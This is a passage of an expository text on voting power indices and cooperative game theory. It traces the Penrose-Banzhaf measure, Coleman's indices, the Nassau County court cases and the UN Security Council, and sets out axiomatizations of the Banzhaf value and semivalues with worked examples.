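Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, started from this identity in 1946. He defined a voter's power as the amount by which the voter's chance of winning exceeds one half, which is β_i/2. He doubled the measure in a 1952 book. He was thinking about the newly founded United Nations, which many people hoped would become a world government. Felsenthal and Machover suggest that the Cold War may partly explain why other researchers forgot his work.

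John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, came to the same measure in 1965 through the US Supreme Court's rulings that each person's vote should count equally. At first he only counted the voting combinations in which a legislator could change the result. He disclaimed any assumption about how likely each combination was, which left him with no reason to count them all equally. *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (Banzhaf, 1968) gave a reason, arguing that a judge should treat the combinations as equally likely because nobody can say in advance which will occur most often. Banzhaf distinguished the power built into the rules from a voter's actual chances, which also depend on things like party strength. To critics who said that decisive votes are rare, he replied that people measure a rope's strength at its breaking point.

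The sociologist James Coleman apparently knew nothing of Banzhaf's work when he published his own version in 1971. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, an earlier version, counted each possible set of voters once, whatever the order of voting. He objected to the Shapley-Shubik index because a legislature's decisions usually leave the winners nothing to divide. He proposed three measures:

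- **The power of the body to act** is the share of all coalitions that win. For the council it is 13/32.
- **A member's power to prevent action** is the member's swings divided by the number of winning coalitions. For A it is 11/13.
- **A member's power to initiate action** is the member's swings divided by the number of losing coalitions. For A it is 11/19.

The absolute Banzhaf index is the harmonic mean of Coleman's last two indices, which for A again gives 11/16. Coleman's pair contains more information than the Banzhaf index because it measures the ability to block and the ability to get something passed separately.

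Douglas Rae had also published a measure in 1969 that is almost the same as the chance of being on the winning side. In *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, Dubey and Shapley (1979) found formally equivalent theories in fields as different as sociology and electrical engineering.

### What normalising destroys

The normalised Banzhaf index gives each voter's share of all the swings, which for the council is (11/25, 5/25, 3/25, 3/25, 3/25). According to Felsenthal and Machover, Banzhaf never proposed this version. He was mostly interested in the ratio of one voter's power to another's, and his followers rescaled the index.

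Rescaling preserves the ratios between players' values within one voting rule, but Napel warns that it does not preserve their probabilistic meaning. A is decisive in 11/16 of votes, but the rescaled value, 11/25, is not the probability of anything comparable.

A voter's normalised Banzhaf index can fall when a change of rule gives that voter more influence. Felsenthal and Machover compare [3; 1, 1, 1, 0] with [3; 1, 1, 1, 1]. Under the first rule, the first three voters must all vote yes for a proposal to pass, and the fourth is a null player. The first voter is decisive only when the second and third both vote yes, which has probability 1/4. Under the second rule, the first voter is decisive when exactly two of the other three vote yes, which has probability 3/8. The first voter's normalised index nevertheless falls from 1/3 to 1/4, because the fourth voter now has influence too.

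The normalised index can also be the same for a committee whose members have considerable influence and one whose members have very little. With five equal members, each member's absolute index is 3/8 under majority rule and 1/16 under unanimity, but the normalised index and the Shapley-Shubik index are both 1/5 under either rule.

Whether this matters depends on what power means. In 1998, Felsenthal, Machover and William Zwicker distinguished influence over whether a bill passes from an expected share of a prize that the winners divide. Unlike a prize, influence has no fixed total, and a change of rule can increase or reduce every voter's influence. The absolute index is a natural measure of influence, and it still makes sense in a secret ballot, where voters could hardly enforce a bargain over shares. Normalising the index treats influence as if it were a prize, which is hard to justify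 and leads to paradoxes when voters merge.

### Nassau County

Banzhaf's best-known example is the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York, whose members cast different numbers of votes. The usual account gives the board of 1964 as

[58; 31, 31, 28, 21, 2, 2].

The two supervisors from Hempstead had 31 votes each, Oyster Bay had 28, North Hempstead 21, and Long Beach and Glen Cove 2 each. Any two of the three largest blocs had enough votes to win, but one of them with all three smaller districts had at most 56 votes and lost. North Hempstead therefore had no swings, even though it held 18% of the votes.

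The arithmetic is right, but the quota is probably wrong. According to *Franklin v. Mandeville* (Gibson 1970), an opinion of New York's highest court, Hempstead cast 49.6% of the board's vote, and the county charter barred any town from casting more than half. Hempstead's 62 votes would be 53.9% of 115, which is over the charter's limit, but they are exactly 49.6% of 125. The votes Hempstead lost to the limit probably still counted towards the total, so a majority was 63.

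| District | Votes | Swings if the quota is 58 | Swings if the quota is 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead, each supervisor | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Oyster Bay | 28 | 16 | 11 |
| North Hempstead | 21 | 0 | 7 |
| Long Beach or Glen Cove | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Raising the quota by five votes gives every district some influence. The example still shows that a large bloc of votes can be powerless, but it is doubtful evidence that North Hempstead's bloc was powerless.

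Courts nevertheless used the method. In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*, Fuld (1967), writing for the same New York court, adopted Banzhaf's standard and required counties with weighted voting to produce a computer analysis. A plan would be invalid, for instance, if a legislator representing 5% of the population could never cast a decisive vote.

In 1972, Nassau County passed a law that measured power by the mathematical possibility of casting a decisive vote and guaranteed every town and city some power (Neaher 1984, *League of Women Voters of Nassau County v. Nassau County Board*). The new rule was [71; 35, 35, 32, 23, 3, 2], which has the same winning coalitions as the old weights with a quota of 63. If that was the old quota, the New York court rejected a voting rule in 1970 and accepted the same rule with different numbers in 1973. The court acknowledged that it had changed its position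 and said that the law on local government had become less strict.

After the 1980 census the rule became [65; 30, 28, 22, 15, 7, 6]. Long Beach, with 7 votes, had three swings, and Glen Cove, with 6, had one. Nassau County's *History* dates the end of the system to 1993, when a federal judge ruled the board unconstitutional.

### Voters who elect voters

Penrose was mainly concerned with two-level voting systems, in which citizens vote in their constituency and a delegate then casts the constituency's vote in an assembly. He asked how much power each delegate should have if all citizens are to have the same influence on the final decision.

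Take a constituency with m = 2k + 1 voters, all tossing fair coins. One voter is decisive when the other 2k split evenly, which has probability

(2k)! / (k! × k! × 2^(2k)).

Stirling's formula, n! ≈ √(2πn) × (n/e)^n, reduces this to about 1/√(πk), or √(2/(πm)). In a constituency of 10,001 people the chance is about 0.8%, and in one of 1,000,001 it is about 0.08%. Each person is therefore about a tenth as likely to be decisive when the constituency is a hundred times as large.

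To change the final decision, a citizen must be decisive in the constituency, and the delegate must be decisive in the assembly. These events are independent, and each delegate's vote is itself a fair coin toss, because a yes majority is as likely as a no majority. The citizen's influence is therefore

√(2/(πm)) × (the delegate's Banzhaf index).

This is the same for everyone when the delegates' indices are proportional to the square roots of their constituencies' populations, which is Penrose's square-root rule. The rule fixes the delegates' power directly and their votes only indirectly. Kirsch (2006) makes the same distinction in *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* when he applies the rule to the Council of the European Union.

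Fuld's opinion instead asked for power in proportion to population. Under Nassau County's 1972 plan, Glen Cove had 1.8% of the people and 5.6% of the normalised power, far too much by the court's standard. But if supervisors followed local majorities and voters tossed coins, residents of Glen Cove and Oyster Bay had almost equal influence. Oyster Bay had 13 times Glen Cove's population, and the square root of 13 is 3.6. This is close to the ratio of their swings, 11 to three, or 3.7.

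Banzhaf's 1968 article applied the same two steps to the US Electoral College. Residents of large states were each less likely to be decisive within their state, but their state's greater power in the Electoral College more than made up for this. By this measure, a New York voter had 3.312 times the power of a voter in the least favoured place. This contradicted a common belief that the system helped small states. The National Grange, which mostly represented rural people in less populous states, had defended the Electoral College for that reason.

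All these results assume that citizens vote independently and that each is equally likely to vote yes or no. A small known bias can change them greatly. If each of 1,000,001 voters independently votes yes with probability 51% instead of 50%, the chance of a tie among the others falls by a factor of about 10^87.

Nobody designing a constitution knows the biases of future votes, so suppose instead that each constituency has its own unknown probability of voting yes, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The number of yes votes among the other 2k voters is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2k. The chance of an even split is 1/(2k + 1), or 1/m, so equal influence now requires power proportional to population. The square-root rule therefore assumes that people's opinions are unrelated to their neighbours', but constituencies usually exist because neighbours share interests. Kirsch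 and Langner (2012), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, use models from statistical physics to study the cases in between.

### Ten to one or a hundred to one?

The degree of correlation between votes also explains the largest difference between the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices in a well-known institution. In the UN Security Council, again ignoring abstentions, a permanent member has a swing when the other four permanent members and at least four elected members are in favour, which can happen in 848 ways. An elected member has a swing when all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members are in favour, which can happen in 84 ways.

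The absolute Banzhaf indices are 848/16,384, or 5.2%, and 84/16,384, or 0.5%. The ratio is about 10 to 1, against 421 to 4, or about 105 to 1, for the Shapley-Shubik index. Both indices count the same swings, but the Banzhaf index gives each one a weight of 1/16,384, while the Shapley-Shubik weights depend on how many members are already in favour:

| Others in favour | Swings of a permanent member | Swings of an elected member | Shapley-Shubik weight per swing |
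|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 210 | 84 | 1/45,045 |
| 9 | 252 | 0 | 1/30,030 |
| 10 | 210 | 0 | 1/15,015 |
| 11 | 120 | 0 | 1/5,460 |
| 12 | 45 | 0 | 1/1,365 |
| 13 | 10 | 0 | 1/210 |
| 14 | 1 | 0 | 1/15 |

An elected member's swings all fall in the row with the smallest weight. A permanent member can also veto a resolution that nearly everyone supports. Its 56 swings in the last three rows account for three quarters of its Shapley-Shubik index but less than 7% of its Banzhaf index.

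If the fourteen other members vote by tossing coins, at least twelve of them will be in favour only 0.65% of the time. The Shapley-Shubik index treats every number from 0 to 14 as equally likely, which raises this probability to 20%. Napel reports Philip Straffin's result that the same weights arise if all members support a proposal with the same probability, itself drawn at random from 0 to 1. Felsenthal and Machover object that this makes the voters behave like clones. But votes are not independent coin tosses either when diplomats negotiate a text before voting on it. Whether the ratio is 10 or 105 depends on how often the members agree, which the Council's rules alone do not determine.

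Coleman's measures show that the permanent members' advantage lies mainly in their power to prevent action. This power is 1 for a permanent member, which can block anything, and about 0.1 for an elected member. Their powers to initiate action are only 2.7% and 0.3%. The Council's own power to act is 2.6%, because only 848 of its 32,768 coalitions win. Coleman found that the Council's structure had nearly immobilised it from the start and that enlargement made it even less able to act. The original Council, which needed the votes of two of its six elected members, had a power to act of 2.8%.

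### From votes to any game

Owen (1975), in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value*, connected the index to games in which coalitions can earn any amount. If each player i joins a coalition independently with probability x_i, the coalition's expected worth, f(x_1, ..., x_n), is the multilinear extension of the game. Each set of players T adds its dividend d(T) to the worth when all its members join, so f is the sum over all T of d(T) times the product of the probabilities of T's members.

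For the glove game,

f = x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 − x_1x_2x_3.

The derivative of f with respect to x_i is the expected marginal contribution of player i. When every probability is 1/2, it is the Banzhaf value:

β_i(v) = (1/2^(n−1)) × the sum over all S without i of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

In the glove game, player 1's derivative is x_2 + x_3 − x_2x_3, which is 3/4 at the midpoint. Players 2 and 3 get 1/4 each. The total is 5/4, although the three players have only 1 to divide. In the joint venture, the total is 15/4, less than the 4 that the firms earn.

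Dividends explain why the players' Banzhaf values can add up to more or less than the worth of the grand coalition. The Banzhaf value gives each member of a coalition with t members d(T)/2^(t−1), so the members together receive t/2^(t−1) of the dividend. That fraction is 1 for single players and pairs, 3/4 for three players and 1/2 for four. Because only 3/4 of a three-player dividend is counted, the total is too high in the glove game, where that dividend is −1, and too low in the joint venture, where it is +1.

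The shortfall can be large. If ten partners earn 1 when all of them take part and nothing otherwise, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/512, and the total is less than 2% of what they earn. This is a partner's correct average contribution to a randomly formed group, since the other nine all join with probability 1/512, but paying each partner that amount would leave almost all the money undivided.

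## Axioms for the Banzhaf value

A derivation of the Banzhaf value from axioms has to put something in the place of efficiency. In *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, Dubey and Shapley simply put the correct total there. Their axioms for simple games are symmetry, the null player property, the transfer axiom and the condition that

the voters' indices add up to (all voters' swings) / 2^(n−1).

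Dubey had derived the Shapley-Shubik index from the same first three axioms and the requirement that the players' values sum to 1, so the two derivations differ only in the required sum.

The proof again starts with unanimity games. Let T have t members. In u_T, each member has a swing whenever the other t − 1 are present, regardless of which of the n − t outsiders are also present. Each member therefore has 2^(n−t) swings, so the fourth axiom sets the total at t × 2^(n−t)/2^(n−1), or t/2^(t−1). Outsiders are null players and get 0, so by symmetry each member of T gets 1/2^(t−1).

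The transfer axiom extends this to every simple game. Einy and Haimanko, in *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom*, use the general formula. Add up the indices for the unanimity games of the minimal winning coalitions, subtract those for the union of every two of these coalitions, add those for the union of every three, and so on. The glove game has minimal winning coalitions 12 and 13, which gives

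(1/2, 1/2, 0) + (1/2, 0, 1/2) − (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) = (3/4, 1/4, 1/4).

### An axiom that contains the answer

The fourth axiom requires the players' power to add up to the total number of swings divided by 2^(n−1). This is a poor reason for counting swings, because nobody would want that total unless they already thought that power was a count of swings. The Shapley value's efficiency axiom doesn't have this problem, since people can believe that payments should add up to the money available without having any view about random orders.

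In *Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf Indices Revisited*, Laruelle and Valenciano characterize the two indices with sets of axioms that differ in a single axiom, and they fix the scale's zero and unit only in the last step. For the Shapley-Shubik index, that axiom requires that if one minimal winning coalition becomes losing and nothing else changes, its members lose as much power in total as the other players gain.

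Suppose ACD can no longer pass a bill in the council [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15]. A, C and D each lose a swing, and B and E each gain one because ACD now needs B or E to pass a bill.

| Index | Loss for each of A, C, D | Gain for each of B, E | Total loss | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | 1/30 | 1/20 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Banzhaf | 1/16 | 1/16 | 3/16 | 1/8 |

For the Banzhaf index, the balance is between individuals instead of totals, so each member loses exactly what each outsider gains. These conditions are easier to judge than a formula for the sum, but they are not much weaker. Einy and Haimanko point out that the balance of totals keeps total power the same in all games, which is efficiency up to a change of scale. The balance between individuals requires a swing to count the same with s − 1 others in favour as with s others, for every s, which is close to assuming outright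 that the size of a coalition doesn't matter.

In *Decomposition of the space of TU-games, Strong Transfer Invariance and the Banzhaf value*, Béal, Rémila and Solal (2014) explicitly assume, for all games, that a player's payoff stays the same when some worth moves between two coalitions that contain the player. The Banzhaf value is the only value that satisfies both this condition and the dummy player property.

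In the joint venture, firm 1 adds 0 when alone, 2 to firm 2, 1 to firm 3 and 4 to both together, an average of 7/4. If we move worth between the four coalitions that contain firm 1 until it adds 7/4 to each, the condition requires its payoff to stay the same. Firm 1 is now a dummy player and must get 7/4, so its original payoff must also be 7/4. The Shapley value fails the condition because moving one unit of worth from coalition 12 to the grand coalition raises firm 1's payoff by 1/6.

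### Merging two players

A more interesting replacement for efficiency came from Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, who asked what happens when two players become one. If player j merges into player i, the merged game v_ij has the players N without j, and

v_ij(S) = v(S) if S does not contain i,

v_ij(S) = v(S ∪ {j}) if S contains i.

In the description of Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry and the Banzhaf value*, player j leaves the game but sits on player i's shoulders. A rule φ is 2-efficient if the merged player always gets what the two got before:

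φ_i(v_ij) = φ_i(v) + φ_j(v).

In the three-player unanimity game, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains all three players and 0 otherwise. The Banzhaf value gives each player 1/4. If two players merge, the result is a two-player unanimity game in which the merged pair gets 1/2, the same as their combined value before. The Shapley value gives each player 1/3, so two players have 2/3 between them. Merging reduces this to 1/2, a loss of 1/6, because they then hold one of two vetoes instead of two of three.

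The Banzhaf value satisfies this condition in every game. Let S be any coalition without i and j. Player i can join S or S ∪ {j}, and player j can join S or S ∪ {i}. These four marginal contributions add up to 2 × [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S)], twice what the merged player adds to S. The Banzhaf value weights each of the four by 1/2^(n−1) and the merged player's contribution by 1/2^(n−2), so, summed over all S, the values of i and j add up to the merged player's value.

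Players can also gain by merging under the Shapley value. In a three-player game, merging changes the combined value of any two players by −d(123)/6, where d(123) is the dividend of all three. Together they receive two-thirds of this dividend before the merger and half afterwards, while what they receive from smaller coalitions does not change. Any two firms in the joint venture would therefore lose 1/6 by merging, and any two glove owners would gain 1/6.

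The absolute Banzhaf index is neutral when two players merge, but the normalised index is not. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) covers the normalised index, which gives each of n players 1/n in a unanimity game. If k of them merge, their combined share falls from k/n to 1/(n − k + 1), unless all n merge. When two of three players merge, they lose 1/6, as they do under the Shapley value.

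### Shrinking a game to two players

Lehrer proved that the Banzhaf value is the only 2-efficient rule that gives the standard solution in two-player games, own worth plus half the surplus. For any three players i, j and k, 2-efficiency fixes the payoffs of three pairs:

φ_i(v) + φ_j(v) = φ_i(v_ij)

φ_i(v) + φ_k(v) = φ_i(v_ik)

φ_j(v) + φ_k(v) = φ_j(v_jk).

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives

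φ_i(v) = [φ_i(v_ij) + φ_i(v_ik) − φ_j(v_jk)] / 2.

The games on the right have one fewer player, so repeating the step reduces a game of any size to two-player games, whose payoffs are already known.

In the joint venture, firms 1 and 2 earn 2 if they merge, firm 3 earns nothing alone, and all three together earn 4. The merged firm gets its own 2 plus half of the remaining 2, or 3 in total. The same calculation gives 5/2 to firms 1 and 3 if they merge, and 2 to firms 2 and 3. Firm 1's payoff is therefore (3 + 5/2 − 2)/2 = 7/4, firm 2's is 5/4 and firm 3's is 3/4.

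### Why symmetry comes free

Casajus (2012) replaced the standard solution with the dummy player property. A rule that is 2-efficient and gives dummy players their own worth must be the Banzhaf value. Neither axiom requires equal payoffs for interchangeable players, so equal treatment has to come from the mergers in 2-efficiency.

Call the payoffs in the three-player unanimity game a, b and c.

1. If player 3 merges into player 1, players 1 and 2 are left with a two-player unanimity game, and player 1 gets a + c.
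2. If player 3 merges into player 2 instead, the result is exactly the same game, and player 2 gets b + c.
3. If players 1 and 2 then merge, the one remaining player is a dummy player and gets 1. So a + b + 2c = 1.
4. Starting with player 2 or player 1 in place of player 3 gives a + 2b + c = 1 and 2a + b + c = 1.

The only solution is a = b = c = 1/4, so each player in the two-player unanimity game gets 1/2. If two players can also earn different amounts alone, Casajus moves the difference to an extra dummy player, uses the same argument, and merges the dummy back in.

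2-efficiency alone implies that a player's payoff doesn't depend on the player's name. Suppose we add a player k who contributes nothing to any coalition. Merging k into i gives back the original game, and merging i into k gives the same game with k in i's position. In both cases the merged player must get the sum of what i and k had before the merger, so k gets the same payoff in i's position as i did.

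This made symmetry redundant in several earlier theorems. Lehrer had included it as an axiom, as had Nowak (1997) in *On an axiomatization of the Banzhaf value without the additivity axiom*, which replaced additivity with marginality. Casajus showed that Nowak's theorem needs neither symmetry nor marginality. He also corrected his earlier claim that the axioms in one of his own theorems were independent.

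He also shows that the axiom in Lehrer's main theorems, which requires only that merging two players never lowers their total payoff, is equivalent under additivity to full neutrality, where merging never changes that total. Additivity makes every payoff in the game −v the negative of the payoff in v, both before and after a merger. Since merging never lowers the pair's total in −v, it never raises the total in v.

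### The conflict with efficiency

The three-player unanimity game also shows that an efficient rule cannot be neutral if it treats equal players equally. Such a rule must give a merged pair 1/2, since the pair and the third player are then in the same position. Neutrality requires the values of each pair to sum to 1/2 before merging as well. Each player therefore gets 1/4, so the total is 3/4 instead of the 1 that efficiency requires.

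*Necessary players and values* (2024) shows that a similar conflict arises without mergers. A player is necessary if no coalition earns anything without them, and one possible rule gives such a player the mean worth of the coalitions they belong to. In the unanimity game, all three players are necessary. Each belongs to four coalitions, only one of which is worth 1, so each again gets 1/4.

Could a rule that treats the players unequally escape? To settle this, theorists usually keep the number of players fixed and let some of them collude. Hans Haller studied two such agreements in 1994, and Malawski later added a third:

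- **Proxy:** one player acts for both, and the other becomes a null player.
- **Association:** either player can bring in both players' resources.
- **Distrust:** neither player contributes anything unless both are present.

The total payoff of a colluding pair depends on the agreement under the Shapley value, but not under the Banzhaf value:

| Agreement | Shapley: two players in the unanimity game | Shapley: right-glove owners in the glove game | Banzhaf: either pair |
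|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Proxy | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Association | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Distrust | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The right-glove owners can double their Shapley payoff by selling only together. According to Béal and colleagues, Casajus proved in 2014 that the dummy player property, together with neutrality to any one of the three agreements, determines the Banzhaf value unless there are exactly two players.

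Van den Brink (2012) proved in *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks* that no rule satisfies efficiency, collusion neutrality and the null player property together. Cho and Ju's (2016) proof for associations, in *Inclusive Collusion Neutrality on Networks*, is short when there are three players.

If players 2 and 3 form an association in u_12, u_13 or u_123, the result is always the same game, in which a coalition wins if it contains player 1 and at least one of the others. By neutrality, players 2 and 3 must have had the same total in all three games. Call it a. Player 3 is a null player in u_12, so player 2 gets a there, and in the same way player 3 gets a in u_13. Let b be the corresponding total for players 1 and 3, and c the total for players 1 and 2. Efficiency in u_12, u_13 and u_23 then requires

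a + b = 1, a + c = 1, b + c = 1.

So a, b and c are all 1/2. In u_123 every pair gets 1/2, so the total is again 3/4. The proof does not use equal treatment.

A rule can be both efficient and neutral to collusion if it gives up the null player property. *Efficiency and Collusion Neutrality of Solutions for Cooperative TU-Games* (van den Brink, 2009) shows that equal division is the only symmetric rule with both properties. It is neutral only because both colluding players stay in the game and each still receives a share. If two of three players merge into one, their combined share falls from 2/3 to 1/2, so equal division is not 2-efficient.

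The other option is to limit who can collude. Cho and Ju arrange the players in a network and let only connected groups form associations. An efficient and neutral rule with the null player property then exists if and only if the network has no cycles. Suppose firm 1 in the joint venture deals with firms 2 and 3, which have no contact with each other. With one firm chosen as the root of the network, each firm receives what it and everyone beyond it can earn together, minus what each branch beyond it can earn alone. Averaging over the three possible roots gives (7/3, 1, 2/3), which adds up to 4. No two neighbours can change their total by forming an association. This result depends on the assumption that firms 2 and 3 cannot talk. If they could agree to deal with firm 1 only together, their total would rise from 5/3 to 8/3.

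### Voters in two tiers

Another replacement for efficiency comes from Penrose's two-level elections. In these elections, a citizen's Banzhaf index is the product of the citizen's index in the constituency and the delegate's index in the assembly. Dubey, Einy and Haimanko showed in *Compound voting and the Banzhaf index* (2005) that this product rule, the transfer axiom and a requirement that power is never negative and not always zero together determine the index.

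In *Composition independence in compound games* (2019), Haimanko found that a weaker condition is enough, namely that a voter's power doesn't depend on the voting rules used in other constituencies. The other axioms are transfer, symmetry, the dummy player property, non-negative power and a mild condition related to efficiency.

Suppose three constituencies each have one delegate, the delegates decide by majority, and constituency 1 has a single voter. If the other two constituencies also have one voter each, the voter in constituency 1 has a Banzhaf index of 1/2 and a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/3. If the other two instead have three voters each, who decide their delegate's vote by majority, the Banzhaf index is still 1/2, but the Shapley-Shubik index falls to 9/35, or about 0.26.

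In Straffin's model of the Shapley-Shubik index, all voters share one unknown probability of voting yes. Majorities in the two larger constituencies therefore agree more often than two single voters would, so the first voter is decisive less often. Independence across constituencies is thus a reasonable demand only if their opinions are unrelated and their rules make yes and no equally likely to win. If both of the larger constituencies required unanimity for a yes vote, their delegates would seldom vote yes, and the first voter's Banzhaf index would fall from 1/2 to 7/32.

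*The algebraic structures of social organizations* (2025) treats inserting one game into another as a general operation and gives a formula for the Banzhaf index of the resulting game. It notes Shapley's own observation that his value is not compatible with this operation.

### Pairs of players and third parties

Haimanko (2018) also weakened 2-efficiency itself in *The axiom of equivalence to individual power and the Banzhaf index*. The weaker axiom requires only that the combined power of two players equal the power of a single player in some game, not necessarily the merged one. Together with the transfer axiom and a few other standard conditions, it singles out the Banzhaf index.

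Casajus and Takeng looked instead at how a merger affects a third player. Under second-order 2-efficiency, player k's loss when a merged pair leaves must equal the sum of k's losses when each of the two leaves separately. In the joint venture, firm 3's Banzhaf value falls by 3/4 if firm 1 leaves and by 1/4 if firm 2 leaves. If firms 1 and 2 merge, firm 3 gets 1 and loses all of it if the merged firm leaves. Under the Shapley value, the separate losses are 5/6 and 1/3, which add up to 7/6 instead of 1.

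Together with the standard solutions for one and two players, this condition again determines the Banzhaf value. The standard two-player solution can be replaced by the requirement that each of two players loses half of their joint dividend when the other leaves. The one-player requirement is then essential, because a rule that gives every player their Banzhaf value plus 1 satisfies the other two conditions. The dummy player property cannot replace the two-player requirement, because giving each player only their stand-alone worth satisfies that property and the remaining conditions.

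### When a merger should change nothing

Neutrality is attractive in accounting, because a change in two departments' joint bill looks arbitrary if they combine only on paper and use the same services as before. But the bills also have to cover the cost, and *Necessary players and values* gives cost allocation as a case where a value needs efficiency to make sense. An accountant who also wants to charge nothing to departments that cause no costs must therefore accept that mergers can change bills.

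In bargaining, neutrality to merging seems wrong even as an ideal, because the right-glove owners would merge to get a better price. Under the Shapley value, merging raises their total from 1/3 to 1/2, at player 1's expense. Under the Banzhaf value, merging lowers player 1's value from 3/4 to 1/2 and nobody gains, which is hard to interpret as a division of money.

Neutrality is best justified when measuring influence, where there is no fixed total to preserve. If votes are like coin tosses, the chance that two voters are decisive as a block equals the sum of their separate chances. However, the coin-toss model gives every coalition the same weight, even though like-minded voters tend to end up on the same side. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) weights coalitions by how cohesive they are. Its axioms lead to a family of modified Banzhaf values with an exponent that the user has to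 choose.

The Banzhaf index does not meet every other plausible consistency condition for influence. Haimanko based a characterization of the Shapley-Shubik index on the property that, when there are no veto players, a voter's power equals its average over the cases where one member drops out. The Banzhaf index lacks this property. In a three-member committee with majority rule, each member's Banzhaf index is 1/2. If one member drops out, the other two each have 1/2 and the inactive member has 0, so each member's average over the three cases is only 1/3.

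The Banzhaf value's neutrality also doesn't extend to mergers of more than two players. In a four-player unanimity game, each player has a Banzhaf value of 1/8, so three of them have 3/8 in total, but they get 1/2 if they merge. In a five-member committee with majority rule, three members have 9/8 in total but get only 1 after merging, even though they now control every decision. The Shapley value is neutral when all the players merge into one, because the merged player gets v(N), the same total the players had before. By Casajus's theorem, no rule that gives dummy players their own worth can be neutral both when two players merge and when all players merge.

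## The family of averaging rules that contains both values

The Shapley value and the Banzhaf value both average a player's marginal contributions, and in both the weights depend only on the size of the coalition joined. Dubey and colleagues found all the other rules of this kind by dropping efficiency and putting nothing in its place. A semivalue, as they define it, meets four conditions:

- It is linear, so adding two games adds the payoffs and doubling every worth doubles them.
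- It is symmetric, so renaming the players only renames the payoffs.
- It is monotonic, so nobody gets a negative payoff in a game where extra members never lower a coalition's worth.
- If every coalition is worth exactly what its members could earn alone, each player gets their own stand-alone worth.

Their theorem is that every semivalue comes from exactly one probability distribution over the numbers t between 0 and 1. Draw t from this distribution and let each of the other players join a coalition independently with probability t. A player's payoff is their expected marginal contribution to the coalition that results. A coalition of s other players therefore has the weight

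p(s) = the expected value of t^s × (1 − t)^(n−s−1).

If every t is equally likely, the weight is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, which gives the Shapley value. If t is always 1/2, every coalition has weight 1/2^(n−1), which gives the Banzhaf value. Fixing t at 0 gives each player their stand-alone worth, and fixing it at 1 gives each player what they add to the grand coalition.

### Why a single distribution is enough

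Let a_k be the payoff of each member in a unanimity game with k members. Every game is a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by its dividend, so the numbers a_1, a_2, a_3, ... determine the rule. The fourth condition sets a_1 to 1. The remaining question is which sequences monotonicity allows.

The glove game gives one restriction. Its dividends are 1 for each productive pair and −1 for all three players, so a right-glove owner gets a_2 − a_3. Nobody does any harm in this game, so a_3 cannot exceed a_2. Larger games restrict the differences between these differences. If any one of three players can earn 1 and more players earn no more, each gets a_1 − 2a_2 + a_3, which also cannot be negative. Continuing in this way yields infinitely many inequalities. A classical theorem about moments says that a sequence starting at 1 satisfies all of them exactly when some distribution over [0, 1]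 has

a_k = the expected value of t^(k−1),

and that there is only one such distribution.

Dubey and colleagues give a second proof, which explains where the coin tosses come from. A semivalue's weights are the probabilities that a player meets each possible coalition of the others. By symmetry, these probabilities do not depend on who the others are. Bruno de Finetti had shown that an infinite sequence of yes-or-no events with this property always behaves like tosses of a single coin whose bias, here t, is random.

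Both proofs require an unlimited supply of players. Suppose only three players exist, and each receives the average of what they add when joining each of the other two alone. This rule meets all four conditions, with a_2 = 1/2 and a_3 = 0, but it cannot extend to a fourth player. In a four-player game where any player alone can earn the full worth of 1, the rule would have to give each player a_1 − 3a_2 + 3a_3 − a_4, which is at most −1/2.

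### From one corner of the cube to the other

Owen's multilinear extension f, whose slopes are the players' expected marginal contributions, shows the whole family in one picture. For the glove game, if each player i joins with probability x_i, it is

f = x_1(x_2 + x_3 − x_2x_3).

When all the probabilities equal t, the point (t, t, t) moves along the diagonal of a cube as t rises from 0 to 1, from the corner where nobody joins to the corner where everyone does. On this diagonal, the slope is 2t − t² for player 1 and t − t² for each of players 2 and 3.

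| Probability t | Player 1 | Player 2 or 3 | Total for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 7/16 | 3/16 | 13/16 |
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| 3/4 | 15/16 | 3/16 | 21/16 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over all t | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1 |

The row for t = 1/2 is the Banzhaf value, and the last row is the Shapley value. The row for t = 1 is the only division in the glove game's core.

The picture also explains efficiency. The total of the slopes at t is the rate at which expected worth grows as t rises. Expected worth rises from 0 at the start of the diagonal to v(N) at the end, so its growth rate averaged evenly over the diagonal is v(N). Any other distribution weights some stretches of the diagonal more than others, so the total need not equal v(N). For example, the slopes at t = 1/3 add up to 1 in the glove game, which equals v(N), but to only 1/3 in a three-player unanimity game,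 where v(N) is also 1.

The Shapley value is the only efficient value in the family. In a unanimity game with k members, efficiency requires a_k = 1/k for every k. These are the moments of the uniform distribution, and no other distribution over [0, 1] has the same moments.

Some conditions that do not fix the total of the players' values also lead to the Shapley value. Haimanko describes a 2024 theorem by Chen and colleagues, who combined the transfer and dummy axioms with a condition called cross-invariance. It requires a voter's power to be the same in every game that treats the same group of voters alike, whatever majority the game requires. Suppose there are three equal voters, and each votes yes independently with probability t. A voter is then decisive with probability (1 − t)² if one vote is enough, 2t(1 − t) if two are needed and t² under unanimity. These probabilities add up to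 1 for every t, so if their averages over t are equal, each average must be 1/3. Cross-invariance is hard to accept for anyone who thinks of power as influence, since a single voter rarely changes the outcome under unanimity.

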